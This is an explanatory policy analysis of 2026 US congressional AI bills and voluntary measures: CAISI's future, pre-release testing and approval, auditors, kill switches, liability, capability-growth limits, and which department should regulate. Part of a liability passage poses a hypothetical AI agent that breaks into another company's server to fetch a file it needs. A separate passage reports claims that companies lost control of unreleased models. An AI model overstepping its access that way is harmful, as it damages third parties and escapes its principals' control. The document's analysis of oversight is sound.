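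None of the proposals has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the newest are mainly useful as drafts for the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

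### Bills that build on CAISI

The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for the AI Security and Innovation Act, Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted a larger amount but postponed the question to avoid endangering the bill.

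The bill's main benefit is to make CAISI permanent, since it would deny the centre any regulatory powers. A commerce secretary could no longer abolish the centre by announcement, and people considering a job there would have less reason to fear that it might close. The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI needs more money and authority, and whether it should move from NIST to another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department. Leaving the hardest questions to a study probably helped the committee to agree.

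Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and the commerce secretary would appoint its director. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office, the bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Besides testing models and writing voluntary standards, CAISI would license "independent verification organisations", private auditors that examine AI developers.

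The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations, according to Transformer. An audit could still be useful, because a company that ignored a written warning would find it harder to claim later that it did not know of the danger. But CAISI would have no more power to stop a release than it has now.

The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The draft was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, as described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the House Democratic Commission on AI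 still opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### Three larger proposals

In July Obernolte and Trahan tried again with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would need about a month to do that many.

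Anyone who trained such a model would have to publish information about it and report serious incidents. Companies with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on developing AI over three years would also have to register, publish a safety plan and undergo an independent audit each year, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the July version. The bill would have overridden state law in only three areas.

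Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, this time without Obernolte as a formal partner, though she says they are still talking. On 2 December Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the text of their SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in Commerce, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. As recently as September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

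| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Jacobs and Beyer, Democrats, and Maloy, a Republican |
| Main requirement | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
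| How officials can stop a model | Block it as dangerous | Refuse approval | Block its release, or issue an emergency order |

The revised FRONTIER Act would be the easiest to carry out, since officials would not have to write safety standards. But without a standard, a developer could not predict which results might lead the government to block its model, a problem Anthropic had in June.

The SAFE AI draft would require the most from officials, who would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. A system that covers only public releases would miss internal use, and a company can use a new model on its own code and computers months before customers see it. Bank and nuclear regulators already station inspectors at the sites they oversee. Inspectors who work beside the same people for years can become too sympathetic to them, so the regulator would need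 enough evaluators to rotate them.

If the government assigned six evaluators to each of eight companies, it would need 48. The Institute for Progress assumed a cost of roughly $350,000 per person for CAISI. At that rate, the evaluators would cost about $17 million a year, most of the $20 million in Obernolte's bill.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a customer asked an AI agent to repair a program and the agent broke into another company's server to get a file it needed, the server's owner could sue the developer. Liability requires few officials because it relies mostly on victims, courts and insurers, and it gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. It protects much less well against a disaster that would cost more than the developer could pay.

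The most unusual provision of the SAFE AI draft would let CAISI limit the pace of AI progress. CAISI could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit what they put into developing models. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Capabilities are harder to measure than computing power, so a limit on them would be hard to enforce. A regulator could set the limit using CAISI's scale for comparing models, for example by allowing a rise of no more than 100 points in six months. A 100-point rise multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about 1.8. But a company close to the limit would have little reason to help testers find its model's full ability.

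Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI only track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presented the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. CAISI would need this kind of data to set a sensible limit.

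### One model release under the MONITOR Act

Suppose an American company finishes training a large model in March and wants to sell access to it in May. Under Schiff's bill, private organisations would do the testing, but the company could not release the model until the government approved it. Whatever procedure Congress prescribes, officials in a system like this would have at least ten tasks:

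1. Decide whether the law covers the model.
2. Confirm that the testing organisation is competent and has no stake in the result.
3. Tell the testers which dangers to look for and what access they need, such as a version without filters.
4. Protect the company's secrets while several organisations handle them.
5. Read the test report and enough of the transcripts to judge whether the testers drew out the model's full ability.
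6. Repeat a sample of the tests.
7. Consult the National Security Agency and the Energy Department about dangers that only classified tests can measure.
8. Approve the model, refuse it or attach conditions, and write down the reasons.
9. Defend the decision if the company challenges it.
10. Follow incidents after the release and decide which updates need a new approval.

Private testers would take over much of the testing but hardly any of these ten tasks. If the tasks take one person 20 weeks per model, 16 models a year would require 320 weeks of work, or about seven full-time reviewers. If each model also had six important updates a year and each took two weeks to check, the office would need four more people. Even if the real workload were three times as large, about 33 reviewers could handle it.

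That is roughly the size of CAISI's whole staff in March 2026, so the centre could not take on the work alongside its other duties, but it is small for a federal regulator. Timing may be the harder problem, because competing companies sometimes release models within days of each other and would all want the same few specialists in biology or cyberattacks. The private testing organisations would also be trying to recruit these specialists.

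Congress would also have to decide what happens when the office is late. Under the export rules, a department that misses its deadline is treated as having no objection. A similar rule for AI would let models through unexamined when officials were busiest. Without any deadline, a slow office could hold back a harmless product for months, as exporters complain BIS does. One compromise would be a fixed deadline that officials could extend once, if a senior official gave the company written reasons.

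Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Unlike now, a company would know about the requirement in advance and have a law to cite if officials treated it unfairly.

### The voluntary route

While Congress works on these bills, the White House relies on its voluntary accord of 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

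The accord's main advantage is that, if the companies meet the deadline, they will have outside auditors before any of the bills could pass. But they will be choosing auditors a month before the standards are due, so a company could hire a firm that turns out to lack the skills to check compliance with them. A company could also choose a lenient auditor, since the government does not license auditors.

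The accord is part of the work of a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The report is therefore due around the end of January. Clayton can see classified evidence that CAISI cannot, and can take a problem directly to the President. But a task force cannot fine a company that breaks a promise, and it may not continue after the President who created it leaves office.

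Critics think voluntary promises will fail when they are most needed. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws.

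*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) makes a similar point. It praises the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but calls for a law that would apply it to all of them. Companies outside the accord have made no such commitment, and those least willing to sign may be the ones that most need checking.

The accord could still inform a later law, for example by showing how long a good audit takes, but only if Congress received the auditors' methods and main findings.

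### Which department should house the regulator

All three December proposals would put the regulator in Commerce. The department already has testers at CAISI and investigators at BIS, which also has experience restricting products. Starting there would avoid the year or two that a new agency might spend finding offices, lawyers and computer systems.

The main objection to the Commerce Department as an AI regulator is that its mission sometimes conflicts with holding back a profitable product. Transformer quotes that mission as being to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Commerce's instruction to CAISI to resist foreign regulation and the government's stake in Intel add to the conflict.

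Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 it split the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. Recently, though, Commerce does not seem to have always favoured industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the department of being slow to restrict Megaspeed, yet in June it restricted Anthropic's two newest models. A bigger problem in both cases was that outsiders could not tell how the department had reached its decision, and moving the regulator out of Commerce would not by itself fix that.

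The case for moving CAISI out of NIST but keeping it in Commerce is stronger. NIST depends on companies sharing technical information voluntarily, and they may share less with an agency that can punish them. A separate bureau could have its own budget and lawyers, and its director would not also have to run a large measurement agency, which CAISI's acting head does now.

The most developed alternative is to give the job to the Energy Department. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an Energy testing programme that would be mandatory above a set amount of computing power, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. Companies could not sell a model across state lines or abroad until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework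 for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Energy has the computers and nuclear expertise for such a programme, but it would also have conflicts of interest because of its supercomputing agreement with AI companies. It also has less experience than Commerce in regulating software sales.

Defense knows the most about military uses, and its National Security Agency already runs the classified cyber tests. But Defense is a large customer of AI developers. Its dispute with Anthropic began because it wanted a product with fewer restrictions. If Defense were the regulator, a company negotiating a contract with it would have reason to fear that a disagreement might affect the company's next safety review. Defense has also cut its independent testing office.

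Other bills would divide the work among departments. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). If Congress passed both this bill and the SAFE AI Act, two secretaries could issue emergency orders about the same model. Congress would have to specify which of them decides, since a delay of minutes might matter.

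An independent agency would be best placed to resist pressure from companies and the rest of the government. Its leaders could have fixed terms, which might deter a President from removing a director after four days, as happened at CAISI. This protection has limits, because President Trump has dismissed members of several independent agencies. A new agency would also start without staff and would still depend on the Energy Department and the NSA for classified tests.

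A separate bureau in Commerce looks like the best choice for the next few years, mainly because the existing testers are scarce and some might leave if they were moved to another department. The law could reduce the conflict of purpose by letting the bureau publish its findings without the secretary's approval. It could also require the secretary to explain in writing any decision to overrule those findings.

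### Whether regulation would outrun capacity or protect large companies

One objection to all the stronger bills is that they would give difficult new duties to a government that already struggles with its existing ones. BIS often misses its legal deadline for export licences. An AI regulator without enough experts might approve whatever the auditors send it, or refuse models it does not understand.

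Supporters can reply that the SAFE AI draft would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, before most other measures take effect. Those measures would start after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Their concern is reasonable, since the Chinese model GLM-5.2 took only six months to match GPT-5.2.

But even the CHIPS Program Office needed nearly two years to build its staff. A regulator whose rules took effect in six months would probably have to enforce them with a fraction of its staff. Congress could shorten the delay for duties that need few officials, such as reporting incidents and publishing safety plans, and keep it for those that depend on a trained team.

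The early emergency power would also be risky without evaluators in place. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If Congress grants the power on the first day and the evaluators arrive a year later, the secretary will have to rely on companies' own claims and hurried tests to judge whether a model meets that standard, much as in June. Funding for a small emergency team should therefore start at the same time as the power.

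The other common objection is that regulation protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that new competitors cannot. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, and critics can reasonably ask whether a leading company would welcome rules that hurt it more than its rivals.

The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act answered that its spending thresholds exempted smaller companies from the main duties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, promised no "one-size-fits-all mandates". If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company just above the $1 billion threshold would spend about 3% of its development budget on them, while a company spending thirty times as much would spend 0.1%. The burden is uneven, but 3% is unlikely to keep out a competitor that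 can already raise $1 billion.

Delay and liability could matter more to new companies than paperwork. A large company can earn money from its older models while it waits for approval, but a new company may have nothing else to sell. A new company would also find it harder to insure itself against a large claim under the SAFE AI draft. Congress could help by having the regulator review a company's first model for free and publish the tests in advance where secrecy is unnecessary.

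Large companies do not always want strict rules, either. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Hashim thought the draft put the company's business interests ahead of its stated safety concerns. If he is right, Anthropic saw more to gain from light rules than from strict ones that might keep competitors out.
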